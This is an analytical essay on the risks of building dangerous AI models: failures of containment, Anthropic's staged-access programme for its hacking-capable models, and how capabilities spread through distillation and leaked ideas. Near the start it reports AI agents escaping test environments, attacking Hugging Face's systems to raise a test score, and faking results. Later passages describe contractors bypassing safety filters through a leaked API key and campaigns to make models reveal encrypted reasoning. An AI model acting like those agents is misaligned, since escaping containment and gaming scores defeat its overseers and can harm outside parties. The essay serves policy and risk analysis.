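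By the time of the Hugging Face attack, METR had documented 44 cases in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped test environments or faked results, The Decoder reports. In *OpenAI's disconcerting hack of HuggingFace*, the AI critic Gary Marcus says he expects more incidents like the Hugging Face attack. He complains that companies deal with AI's problems after they appear instead of planning for them.

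The more favourable view is that the failures were limited and the companies corrected them. Nobody has reported the loss of frontier weights. OpenAI told the software's supplier about the flaws its agents had found, published a long account of its mistakes and let outsiders examine more than a thousand transcripts. Anthropic searched for its own failures and disclosed them. Supporters of containment can also argue that OpenAI never tried full containment, because it left its monitors off and gave supposedly isolated agents a shared service with an internet connection.

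The incident doesn't show that a developer with working monitors, a properly closed network and staff who are ready to stop a test would fail. But the argument for building depends on what companies do, and OpenAI, one of the richest and most experienced developers, ran some of its most dangerous tests without those protections, though none of them required a scientific breakthrough. It already had the monitors, and its staff could have stopped the tests in June.

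Luck also helped limit the damage. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". The agents' goal was a better test score, and their attack faded partly because many of their runs ended on 12 July. Agents working for a thief, or with a more harmful goal of their own, could have done much more damage with the same access.

Most of the evidence that the corrections work comes from tests the companies ran themselves, after they knew what had gone wrong. OpenAI warns that future incidents may look different. Better evidence would come from outside teams trying to defeat the new controls with the newest models, and from security staff responding in time without advance warning.

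The incidents weaken the claim that a developer can build a dangerous model first and rely on containment afterwards, though they provide little evidence about how likely weights are to leak. The research model in the July attack began escaping its limits while OpenAI was still training it. A developer that cites containment as a reason to build should have the sandboxes, monitors and rules for stopping in place before training starts, and should apply them to every test as well as to the finished product.

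## The case for staged access, and how it has held

A dangerous model that only its developer uses does little for a hospital or a water company that will one day face attackers with a similar model. Supporters of staged access want the developer to let vetted defenders use the model first. The defenders look for weaknesses in their own systems and fix them, and other people get access later, usually with more safeguards. If the fixes come in time, attackers who later gain the same ability will have fewer weaknesses to exploit. Building the model could then make the world safer than not building it.

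Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the best-documented test of this idea. Since April 2026, it has let organisations that maintain important software use the company's Mythos models, which are unusually good at hacking.

### When a head start reduces the danger

Staged access works only if defenders repair their systems before attackers get a similar model, vetting keeps out people who would misuse the model, and the weights stay with the developer.

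How much risk of a leak is worth taking depends on whether attackers would get the ability anyway. Suppose they have a 50% chance of getting it from another source, and a head start for defenders would halve the damage. If the developer doesn't build its model, the expected harm is 50% of the full damage. If it does build, and attackers have a 20% chance of getting the model before defenders have fixed anything, the expected harm is 20% plus a quarter of the remaining 80% (a 50% chance of half the damage), or 40%, so building is better. But if the chance of an early leak is 40%, the expected harm rises to 55%, which is worse than not building.

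More generally, let *r* be the chance that attackers would get the ability anyway, *f* the share of the damage that a head start prevents, and *q* the chance of an early leak. Building reduces the expected harm if *q* + (1 − *q*) × *r* × (1 − *f*) is less than *r*. The table shows the highest *q* for which this holds.

| Chance that attackers get the ability anyway | If a head start prevents 10% of the damage | If it prevents 50% |
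|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 5% |
| 50% | 9% | 33% |
| 90% | 47% | 82% |

Someone who expects a rival to release a similar model soon can accept a large risk of a leak, even if the head start achieves little, but someone who thinks the ability would otherwise stay rare should accept almost none. Staged access doesn't settle the earlier disagreement about whether a rival will build the model anyway, so it doesn't settle how much risk to accept.

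Building the model can raise r, which the calculation treats as fixed. Zvi's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes several ways Anthropic's work speeds up other developers. Some distil its models or use Claude in their own AI research, and every impressive model shows investors what is possible. So a developer that cites its rivals to justify building a model may be helping them catch up.

### Fifty organisations and a model for hacking

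Anthropic announced Glasswing on 7 April 2026 with 11 partners, including Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations also received access to the model, Claude Mythos Preview. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Project Glasswing to Use AI to Fix Software Bugs With AI* reports that Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

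The partners could use the model only for cybersecurity. Once their credits ran out, they would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, five times the price of Anthropic's previous best model, according to Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release*.

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for hacking. It attributed the model's hacking ability to general improvements in programming and reasoning. This supports the objection that developers can't always tell beforehand which models will be dangerous.

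Mythos Preview showed considerable skill at finding and exploiting software flaws. It found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that people had missed for 27 years. The search took 1,000 runs and cost about $20,000 in computing. In a test on the part of the Firefox browser that runs JavaScript, the model produced a working attack 72% of the time, compared with less than 1% for Claude Opus 4.6. The test left out Firefox's other layers of defence, so these attacks would not have taken over a real user's computer.

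Anthropic also had commercial reasons to hold the model back. Understanding AI points out that the company was short of computing power and probably couldn't have served such an expensive model to everyone. Restricting access also made it harder for competitors to learn from the model. These motives make the launch weaker evidence that a company will restrict a model when doing so costs it a lot of money, though the head start is just as useful to defenders.

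Deciding who counts as a defender is also hard. The NSA reportedly had access to Mythos Preview in April, while CISA, the American agency that protects civilian networks, apparently did not, according to techyes' *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation* (2026). The NSA also breaks into foreign systems, and it might keep secret the flaws that an AI model finds, as it did with the flaw that EternalBlue exploited.

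### Finding flaws faster than people can fix them

By 22 May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 flaws they rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries a large share of internet traffic, found 2,000 bugs in its most important systems, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of Firefox, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6.

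The Firefox comparison is especially useful because it suggests how much Mythos Preview added to what a less dangerous model could do. Lipsitch and Inglesby wanted supporters of risky flu research to make the same kind of comparison. The comparison wasn't controlled, since the two versions of Firefox were different and Mozilla may have searched harder the second time, but these factors seem unlikely to explain a tenfold difference.

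Progress has been much slower in open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. It either asks an outside security firm to check each possible flaw or reports it directly to the software's maintainers. Anthropic's disclosure dashboard (2026) tracks the results. The figures for May come from Anthropic's first update and from Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), a message to a security mailing list that copied the dashboard's text at the time.

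| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Reported flaws with a known patch | 97 | 629 |
| Share of reported flaws with a known patch | 6% | 12% |

The share doubled, but the number of reported flaws without a known patch tripled, from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched three. At that rate, they would need almost four years to clear the backlog, even if Anthropic never reported another flaw. These figures probably overstate the problem, because some of the reports are mistaken and some patches go unannounced.

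Repairs don't take that long. In May, Anthropic put the average time to patch a serious bug at two weeks. But there are too few people to do the work, and some maintainers had asked Anthropic to report flaws more slowly. Companies that employ their own programmers can move much faster. Business customers using Claude Opus 4.7, a model already on general sale, patched more than 2,100 flaws in their own code in about three weeks.

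Anthropic's launch spending doesn't match this bottleneck very well. The credits, which mostly help people find flaws, were worth up to 25 times as much as the donations to open-source groups. Many partners also use the model to write patches, but a volunteer still has to check that each patch doesn't break something else.

A patch protects only the people who install it, as WannaCry showed. Until users update, it can also help attackers. Anyone can compare the old and new versions of an open-source program to see what the patch changed, and an AI model makes it much quicker to turn that information into an attack.

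### Doubts about Anthropic's figures

The security expert Bruce Schneier responded to the May results in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, calling the project "a fantastic PR move" and denying that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. He noted that almost nothing had been patched and complained that Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. Anthropic has a good reason to withhold details of unfixed flaws, since those details would help attackers. But this also means that outsiders can't check most of its claims until long after it makes them.

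The most detailed criticism comes from Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells information about software flaws. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts only 217 fixed flaws, not 629. Both numbers come from Anthropic. The 629 is the dashboard's total, and the 217 is from a public ledger that lists each finding Anthropic has made public.

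*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) had already reported the mismatch two months earlier, with 421 patches on the dashboard and 202 in the ledger. By November, the dashboard had gained 208 fixes and the ledger 15. Garrity treats the 15 as a sign that repairs have stalled, but the ledger may be behind, since Anthropic updates it in occasional batches. Nobody seems to have reconciled the two counts. Even by the higher count, about seven in eight of the reported flaws had no known patch.

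Some of the findings may also be less serious than Claude's ratings suggest. Garrity looked at flaws that both Claude and the programs' maintainers had rated, and found that Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. The maintainers' ratings are probably more reliable, because they know whether an attacker could ever reach the faulty code.

Anthropic reports that outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed. That figure includes real bugs that somebody had already reported or that maintainers are unlikely to fix, so not every confirmed finding leads to a useful repair. Results can be much worse without a review. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). By early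 November he had rejected 19 as not vulnerabilities and confirmed six, all of low severity. One well-tested program may not be typical, but reports like these take up the time of the maintainers Glasswing depends on.

The ledger also lists about 1,650 duplicates, up from two in September. Garrity had warned that if Anthropic was slow to report its findings, other people would discover the same flaws. If that explains most of the duplicates, other people are fixing these flaws without Anthropic's help, but attackers may be finding them too.

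VulnCheck has traced 442 entries in the standard public register of software flaws to Anthropic, about 0.5% of this year's total, and knows of attackers using only two of them. Garrity takes this as evidence that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, though he doesn't dispute that AI is valuable for finding flaws. Another possible explanation is that defenders fixed the flaws before attackers learned about them, which is what Glasswing is for. The count is also a poor measure of the flaws found in big technology companies' products, because the companies can fix them without crediting Anthropic in a public register.

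### From vetted partners to the public

Glasswing grew quickly. On 2 June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the addition of about 150 organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it got access. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need the most advanced tools, far more than the expanded group included.

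In the same announcement, Anthropic wrote that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had safeguards good enough to release such a model to everyone. A week later, it released one in two versions, which Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) describes. The public got Claude Fable 5, which passes certain requests about hacking, biology, chemistry and distillation to a weaker model. Organisations that already had Mythos Preview got Claude Mythos 5, with some of the safeguards removed.

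The partners had exclusive access to a model of this class for nine weeks. Under Glasswing, the main protection was that Anthropic chose the users. With Fable 5, Anthropic relies on software to recognise dangerous requests from anyone. Such requests are difficult to recognise in cybersecurity, because a programmer looking for a flaw to fix and a criminal looking for one to exploit may ask the same question.

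Anthropic concluded from its tests of the new models that breaking the cyber safeguards was "extremely difficult (though not impossible)". Outsiders can't easily tell whether the safeguards got much better in the week before the release or the company changed its mind about how good they needed to be. If the safeguards work, ordinary users still can't use the models' hacking ability, and defenders keep their head start.

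Anthropic also started storing all traffic on Mythos-class models for 30 days, according to a company policy quoted in the forum discussion *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, which a user called lebovic started. These records could help Anthropic spot someone who spreads a harmful project over many innocent-looking requests. But one commenter objected that the records could include the entire code of the program a customer was working on. A customer looking for its own weaknesses would then be leaving sensitive material with another company.

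After the release, a US government directive forced Anthropic to disable Fable 5 worldwide, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags*. Anthropic could not have disabled a leaked copy.

In September, Anthropic replaced the pair with Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, which it described as having the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released. Each new generation may find flaws that the last one missed, so defenders who have just finished one list of repairs may have to start on another.

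### Contractors with access that nobody had planned

Vetting failed within weeks of Glasswing's launch. In April 2026, a reporter discovered that unauthorized people had gained access to Mythos Preview. Hüsch, an expert quoted in techyes, said the case showed how many people might be able to get in, even without much technical skill.

Anthropic described what may be the same incident in its August risk report. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), a few contractors at companies that Anthropic pays to label training data exploited a flaw to get an API key, a password that lets software use a model. They then used several models for purposes outside their assigned work. The route stayed open for several weeks, and for about two of them it gave access to Mythos Preview without the filters that block help with biological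 weapons.

Anthropic stopped the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and it says nobody took weights or customer data. It is more worrying that the company took weeks to find out and learned of it only from an outsider's tip. After reviewing the logs, Anthropic judged the risk to be low. Zvi agreed that biological misuse was unlikely and worried more that someone could have used the key for distillation.

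The same risk report disclosed a much larger gap. Anthropic introduced filters against biological weapons in May 2025, but until April 2026 they did not work on the platforms where contractors rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access during those eleven months, and they produced around 133 million exchanges. An internal setting had switched off both blocking and logging, so dangerous requests left no record that a person could review.

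Outside companies had vetted these contractors for Anthropic. In the risk report, as quoted by The Next Web, Anthropic admits that many of those companies could not have screened out even the less capable of the weapon-makers it plans for. If one person in 100,000 wanted to make such a weapon, a random group of 50,000 people would have a 39% chance of including at least one such person. Anthropic also thinks a determined group could probably have got someone hired, for example to test the models for dangerous answers.

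Anthropic later had one of its models check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate safety testing. Staff read those 62, along with 30 of the tests, and found no clear misuse. This is reassuring, although the model could have missed carefully disguised harmful requests.

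Anthropic thinks it very unlikely that the gap did any real harm, partly because most of the conversations were short. But it overlooked these platforms entirely in its previous risk report, in February 2026, and has since raised its estimate of the risk at that time from "very low" to "low". It also expects there may be similar problems it doesn't know about.

The contractors reached the model by a route where Anthropic had not switched the filters on. Neither failure involved defeating a filter with a clever prompt. Zvi concludes that someone who claims to have got past a company's filters may well have avoided them altogether. A developer can spend months making its filters almost impossible to fool and still leave 50,000 people with unfiltered access. Similarly, Anthropic overlooked test environments when it improved its security.

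### A limit on use, but not on theft

Staged access controls who can send questions to a model, but it doesn't make the weights harder to steal. A foreign intelligence service that breaks into the developer's servers can ignore the list of approved partners, the cybersecurity-only terms and the filters. Staged access can even make the model a more attractive target, because thieves learn that it is worth stealing when the developer announces that it has found serious flaws in every major operating system.

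Every new partner also adds a possible route to the model. If each partner has a 0.5% chance per year of letting an outsider use its account, the chance of at least one failure in a year is 22% with 50 partners and 63% with 200. The developer can cut off an outsider who uses a partner's account, but even a few weeks of access might be enough to find flaws worth exploiting. Criminals already sell access to the accounts with relaxed safeguards that AI companies give to vetted security professionals.

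The weights may also end up on other companies' machines. Google, for instance, offered Mythos Preview to Glasswing participants through its own cloud service.

Glasswing has also created a store of unreported flaws that is worth stealing. By November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 of the 37,966 possible flaws its models had found, leaving almost 33,000 unreported. Many of these are probably duplicates, mistakes or too minor to matter, but a thief who got the details could find some working ways into widely used software without needing the model. To guard against this, Anthropic publishes only a coded fingerprint of each finding before it discloses the flaw, which lets people confirm later what the company knew without revealing it in advance. The full descriptions still have to be stored somewhere, and they could leak, as the NSA's EternalBlue did.

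Glasswing has also produced benefits to weigh against these risks. Mozilla's 271 repairs alone are good evidence that the project is more than publicity, and several large software companies have been releasing patches much faster than before. Nobody has measured how many attacks this prevented, so the share of damage that a head start avoids is still a guess. That share is probably much larger for a browser with a professional security team than for an open-source program maintained by one volunteer.

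The slower group has little time. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Most of the flaws it had reported to open-source maintainers still had no known patch in November. If the forecast is right, attackers could soon search the same code with similar tools.

The argument is also much stronger for software than for biology, where defences take far longer to put in place. Vetted scientists might use a dangerous model to design vaccines or better ways to detect outbreaks, but a nine-week head start would achieve very little, so a developer would have to keep the weights secure for years.

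Even for software, widening access helps only if somebody can fix the flaws the model finds. A new partner with its own programmers can start repairing its code immediately, but scanning another thousand volunteer-run projects mostly adds to the backlog of unfixed flaws unless the developer also pays people to fix them.

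## How dangerous capabilities spread without stolen weights

Anthropic expected other developers to match Claude Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, although nobody is known to have stolen its weights. Other companies can develop a similar model independently, train one on the original's answers, or use the ideas behind it. If attackers will soon have the same ability anyway, a leak mostly gives it to them earlier, and the harm it adds depends on how long secrecy would have kept the ability scarce.

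### How long secrecy lasts

The most useful measure of how fast dangerous capabilities spread is how far open-weight models trail the best closed ones, because anyone can download an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, put the lag at about four months in May 2026. In July, Britain's AI Security Institute put it at four to seven months on cyber tasks. 80,000 Hours, a non-profit best known for careers advice, reports that China's best models score about as well on dozens of tests as American models did six and a half months earlier.

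The figures differ partly because they compare different things and use different tests. The last one compares two countries, and not every Chinese company publishes its best model. The AI researcher Nathan Lambert argues in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* that open-weight models keep pace better on well-known tests than on varied real work. In April 2026, he estimated the overall delay at 6 to 18 months. He was more optimistic that open models would stay close in programming, because they can learn from so much public code, and he guessed that most of Mythos's hacking skill came from programming skill.

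Measuring the lag from a model's release also leaves out the time when the model existed only inside the company. Thieves could have stolen it during that time, so a leak may put attackers further ahead than these figures suggest.

The table shows how many months earlier a leak would give attackers the ability, if an equally capable open-weight model eventually arrived. The 13-month column uses the lag that researchers would expect for Chinese models based on computing power alone, according to 80,000 Hours.

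| Time from the model's completion to the leak | If the lag is 4 months | If it is 6.5 months | If it is 13 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 | 5.5 | 12 |
| 3 months | 1 | 3.5 | 10 |
| 6 months | 0 | 0.5 | 7 |

If others can soon match a model's capabilities, an early leak does much more harm than a late one. Developers therefore have most reason to guard a model closely when it is new, which is also when their researchers most want to experiment with it.

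Models with equal test scores aren't necessarily equally dangerous, though. A company that publishes its weights might match the leaders at programming but deliberately leave out some dangerous skills, as Moonshot says it did with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Secrecy could then keep those skills scarce for much longer than six months.

### Copying a model through its answers

Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, is probably one reason the lag is so short. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, explains that a developer can target specific skills by choosing what to ask the stronger model and how often. Someone who wanted a model good at finding software flaws could send the stronger model thousands of programs to check and train their own model on the results.

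The stronger model's chain of thought is the most valuable material because it shows how the model reached an answer. Companies such as OpenAI therefore show customers only a summary of it.

In September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) names DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI. The agencies say these companies have extracted billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok models since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They describe distillation as the core of the companies' strategy.

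According to the agencies, the companies buy premium subscriptions in bulk and send requests through middlemen called "transfer stations", which hide where the requests come from. If an American provider blocks one route, software switches to another.

Just Security reports that Anthropic traced more than 16 million exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, which had used over 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 per account, which a busy programmer could plausibly reach. Anthropic also says that Alibaba alone exchanged more than 151 million messages with Claude in three months, according to 80,000 Hours.

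The details of the American accusation deserve some caution. The agencies list American models that they say DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models. But the list includes GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have had later versions of DeepSeek's models in mind.

They also say that Moonshot used "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Moonshot denied in July that K3 came from distillation, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says actors linked to China-based Moonshot AI spearheaded a campaign*. Fable 5 had been public for less than eight weeks by the end of that month, so its answers could have helped with fine-tuning but probably came too late for most of K3's pre-training.

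American companies have also accused one another of distillation. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* mentions OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted in court to training models at his company, xAI, on the output of OpenAI's models.

80,000 Hours cites an estimate by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that distillation closes roughly half the gap between American and Chinese models. That would be like giving Chinese companies four times as many chips. The estimate is consistent with the observed gap of six and a half months, which is half the 13 months expected from the difference in computing power. But good engineering also narrows the gap, and DeepSeek is known for getting a lot out of few chips, so it is hard to say how much of the narrowing comes from distillation.

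### How much OpenAI's defences stop

A developer that prevented distillation could keep its lead for longer. OpenAI has concentrated on protecting the chain of thought, which it encrypts before sending it to the customer's software. The software sends the encrypted text back with the next request, so OpenAI doesn't have to store it.

In July 2026, people tried to get round the encryption by copying an encrypted block from one conversation into another and asking the model there to reveal its contents. OpenAI says people associated with Moonshot were at the centre of the campaign, though it isn't sure that everyone involved was working together. Tom's Hardware reports that the attackers sent 16,000 such requests in two days from more than 4,000 accounts. OpenAI had stopped the campaign by 28 July, but it hasn't said how often the attempts worked.

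Independent researchers had shown that the approach could work. They gave the encrypted reasoning of frontier models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to weaker models from the same companies, which wrote it out in plain text. The researchers could not repeat these attacks after the companies responded to their report.

OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes a test of the company's improved defences. AI attackers tried to recover reasoning that a model had produced while answering an earlier prompt. They succeeded an average of 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra with the new ones.

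Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Strengthens AI Model Safeguards Against Unauthorised Attacks* reports that when the attackers instead targeted the reasoning behind the current request, their success rate fell from 22.9% to 0.9%. Both results combine six attacking models, which were given only what an ordinary customer would see.

OpenAI made several changes at once. It trained the new models to refuse requests for their reasoning and added filters for questions and answers. If somebody edits an earlier message, the service now discards the reasoning that followed it. Older models with weaker protection can no longer read the new models' encrypted blocks.

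The drop in the success rate is useful because distillation takes many pieces of reasoning, whereas someone stealing weights needs to succeed only once. July's 16,000 requests would have produced about 8,600 pieces of reasoning at a 54% success rate, but only 32 at 0.2%.

But the test measured how well attackers could extract hidden reasoning, and a company can distil a model without that reasoning. OpenAI designed and ran the test itself, so people using other methods may do better than its automated attackers did.

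OpenAI also studied how much the hidden reasoning adds by training two copies of the same model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One copy learned from the exact reasoning, and the other learned only from the answers, summaries and tool use that a customer would see.

After the initial training, the copy with the exact reasoning usually did better on cybersecurity tests. After further training, it was ahead only when the models could use the most computing power tested, according to OKdiario's *OpenAI dice que intentan copiar el razonamiento interno de sus modelos* (2026). With less computing power, the other copy did better. Hiding the reasoning may therefore slow the spread of hacking skills, but the material customers can see is also valuable.

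OpenAI warns that a model trained on harmless programming answers may also get better at hacking. This is a weakness of staged access, because even if a filter blocks every request for a cyberattack, a distiller can collect thousands of ordinary answers and use them to make another model better at hacking.

Companies can also look for the accounts involved. Every week, OpenAI takes action against thousands or tens of thousands of accounts that it links to unauthorised distillation. The American agencies recommend watching for accounts that run day and night or reach their usage limits immediately. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes their advice to switch suspected distillers to a weaker model without telling the customer. A legitimate programmer who is wrongly suspected will get worse answers and not know why.

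Protecting the weights becomes more important as a company gets better at preventing distillation, the copying of a model through its answers. If the lag grew from 6.5 months to 13, defenders would have more time to prepare, but a leak one month after the model was finished would give attackers 12 extra months instead of 5.5.

### Ideas that leave with people

A model with no outside users is very hard for outsiders to distil, but the ideas behind it, such as a new training method or a more efficient design, can still spread. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues list 44 ways outsiders could obtain such ideas. The experts they consulted thought many of those that exploit people rather than computers were highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs.

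Leaks can be accidental. A researcher may reveal too much in a conference talk or while chatting with a friend at another company. Someone may read an important result on a screen. The idea may take only a few sentences to explain, so a cap on outgoing data would not stop it.

Capabilities also spread when staff change jobs. A researcher who joins a rival brings years of knowledge about which methods worked and which failed. A contract can forbid them to reveal secrets, but their former employer will find it hard to tell whether their new work depends on what they learned in their old job.

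Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a company whose methods were two years behind the leader's would need about eight times as much computing power to train an equally good model. Learning the leader's methods would remove that disadvantage.

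A thief can also work out some of these ideas from stolen weights, which may help the thief build the next model. A leak therefore does some additional harm even if an equally capable open-weight model comes out a month later, especially if the thief is a state with its own researchers and chips.

As their main defence, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend dividing information so that few people know all of an important method. This slows the spread of ideas, but it can't stop another company from thinking of them independently.

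### A discovery that threatens encryption

A model may also discover something that remains dangerous without the model, as with the encryption discoveries that US officials disclosed in December 2026. In a joint statement on 2 December, the NSA, CISA and the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director warned that the discoveries affect "some cryptographic systems currently in use", though not yet in a way that threatens them widely (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*).

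The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026) reports that the statement does not identify the systems affected. The companies haven't explained what they found either. Arab News' *Tech companies call for encryption systems upgrade as cybersecurity fears mount* reports that Matthew Prince, the chief executive of Cloudflare, said he had been briefed and that it was "a big deal", but that he couldn't give all the details yet. Outsiders therefore can't judge how practical the attacks are.

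CyberScoop's *Here’s what Anthropic found when it turned Mythos loose on encryption algorithms* describes weaknesses that Mythos Preview found in a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES and in a proposed method for resisting future quantum computers. Days before the government's statement, Anthropic announced that unreleased Claude models had found another theoretical attack, which it said nobody could yet use in practice.

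A new way to break encryption might fit into a short paper or program. A thief could use it without the weights of the model that discovered it, and perhaps without many chips. CBS News' *NSA urges agencies to strengthen defenses* points out that AI companies have recently proved vulnerable to hacking and that thieves might steal such methods from them. Even if a developer's weights were perfectly secure, a thief could get the method from meeting transcripts and Slack messages like those Cathedral reached at Anthropic, if staff had discussed it there.

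The danger could also last much longer than the lag between models. Officials in the US and Britain want organisations to switch to quantum-resistant encryption by the start of 2031. If open-weight models stay four to seven months behind, somebody may well use one to find the same method years before the switch is complete. The switch also won't protect encrypted information that has already been copied, and according to the NSA, adversaries are collecting such information now in the hope of reading it later.

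One argument against building dangerous models is that they created a new secret that companies now have to protect. But the weaknesses existed before any model found them, and a hostile government might have discovered them first and told nobody. The AI companies reported their findings, whereas the NSA initially kept the flaw behind EternalBlue secret. How much the companies' warning helps depends on whether organisations replace their encryption before attackers learn the method.

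### The cost of running a stolen model

A whole model is harder to spread than a method because the recipient needs the hardware to run it. Lambert estimated that Mythos might have about 8 trillion weights. He guessed that running a model that size would take about 100 Nvidia H100 chips and cost about $10,000 a day, and that it might still be slow. He warned readers not to treat these estimates as fact.

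His figures are at least consistent. At one byte per weight, 8 trillion weights take up 8 terabytes, which is the combined memory of 100 H100s. If a thief stored the weights as compactly as Kimi K3's are stored, fewer than 60 chips could hold them, though running the model would need some extra memory.

At Lambert's price of $10,000 a day, a month's rent would be $300,000. The search in which Mythos Preview found the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD cost about $20,000, or two days' rent. A thief with a slower setup might need longer, but organised criminals could still afford it. A group with enough chips could also sell access to customers without chips.

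Export controls don't reliably keep chips from foreign companies, because the companies can rent them abroad. 80,000 Hours describes four Chinese engineers who flew to Malaysia in 2025 to train a model on about 300 rented servers. Sending their data over the internet might have taken months, so they carried it on hard drives, 15 to a suitcase. They planned to fly home with the finished model.

A thief also needs software that lets the model use tools and work through long tasks. Lambert thought Mythos probably depended on innovations of this kind, and expected the cost and difficulty to keep it from most people. He concluded that models like it would make the best attackers stronger without giving everyone the same power. This is reassuring about amateurs, but much less so about the well-funded groups most capable of stealing weights.

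Some of Mythos's abilities may not require a large model. The security company AISLE found that small models could detect the same flaws as Mythos Preview when researchers showed them the relevant code. This suggests that an attacker with a small model could already do part of the work, which would reduce the harm from a leak of Mythos.

But choosing the relevant code may be the hardest part. A large program has thousands of sections, and nobody searching for a new flaw knows which one contains it. An attacker could show a small model every section, but if the program had 100,000 sections and the model wrongly flagged 1% of them, someone would have to check about 1,000 false alarms. The attacker would also have to turn the flaw into a working attack, which a detection test doesn't measure. Mythos Preview stood out partly because it could do this.

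### Building the first model can start the spread

The evidence that capabilities spread fast supports the view that a leak would add little harm. If criminals will be able to download a similar model within six months anyway, stealing the weights gives them at most a six-month head start and whatever ideas they can extract from the weights.

The same evidence is less reassuring about the decision to build, because distillation requires a stronger model to copy, and much of the research that leaks from a company was done to build its models.

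Fable 5, the public counterpart of Mythos 5, may be an example. If the American agencies are right about Kimi K3, a model family that Anthropic had first restricted to about 50 organisations influenced an open-weight model within a few months, without anyone stealing weights.

This doesn't show that Mythos's hacking ability reached K3. Anthropic designed Fable 5 to pass certain requests about hacking to a weaker model, and Moonshot may have wanted Fable 5's answers for ordinary programming. But given OpenAI's warning about harmless answers, the filters may not have kept all the dangerous skills out of K3.

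How much a developer could slow the spread by not building a model depends on its lead and on whether a rival would build the model anyway. Suppose the leader is three months ahead, and an open-weight model follows the first closed one by six and a half months. If only the rival builds, the open-weight model arrives about nine and a half months after the leader could have built its own, a delay of three months. If none of the leading developers build, the delay could be much longer, because the companies behind them have no stronger model to distil and must rely on their own chips and ideas.

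The company in the lead contributes most to the spread, because its answers and ideas are the ones most worth copying.
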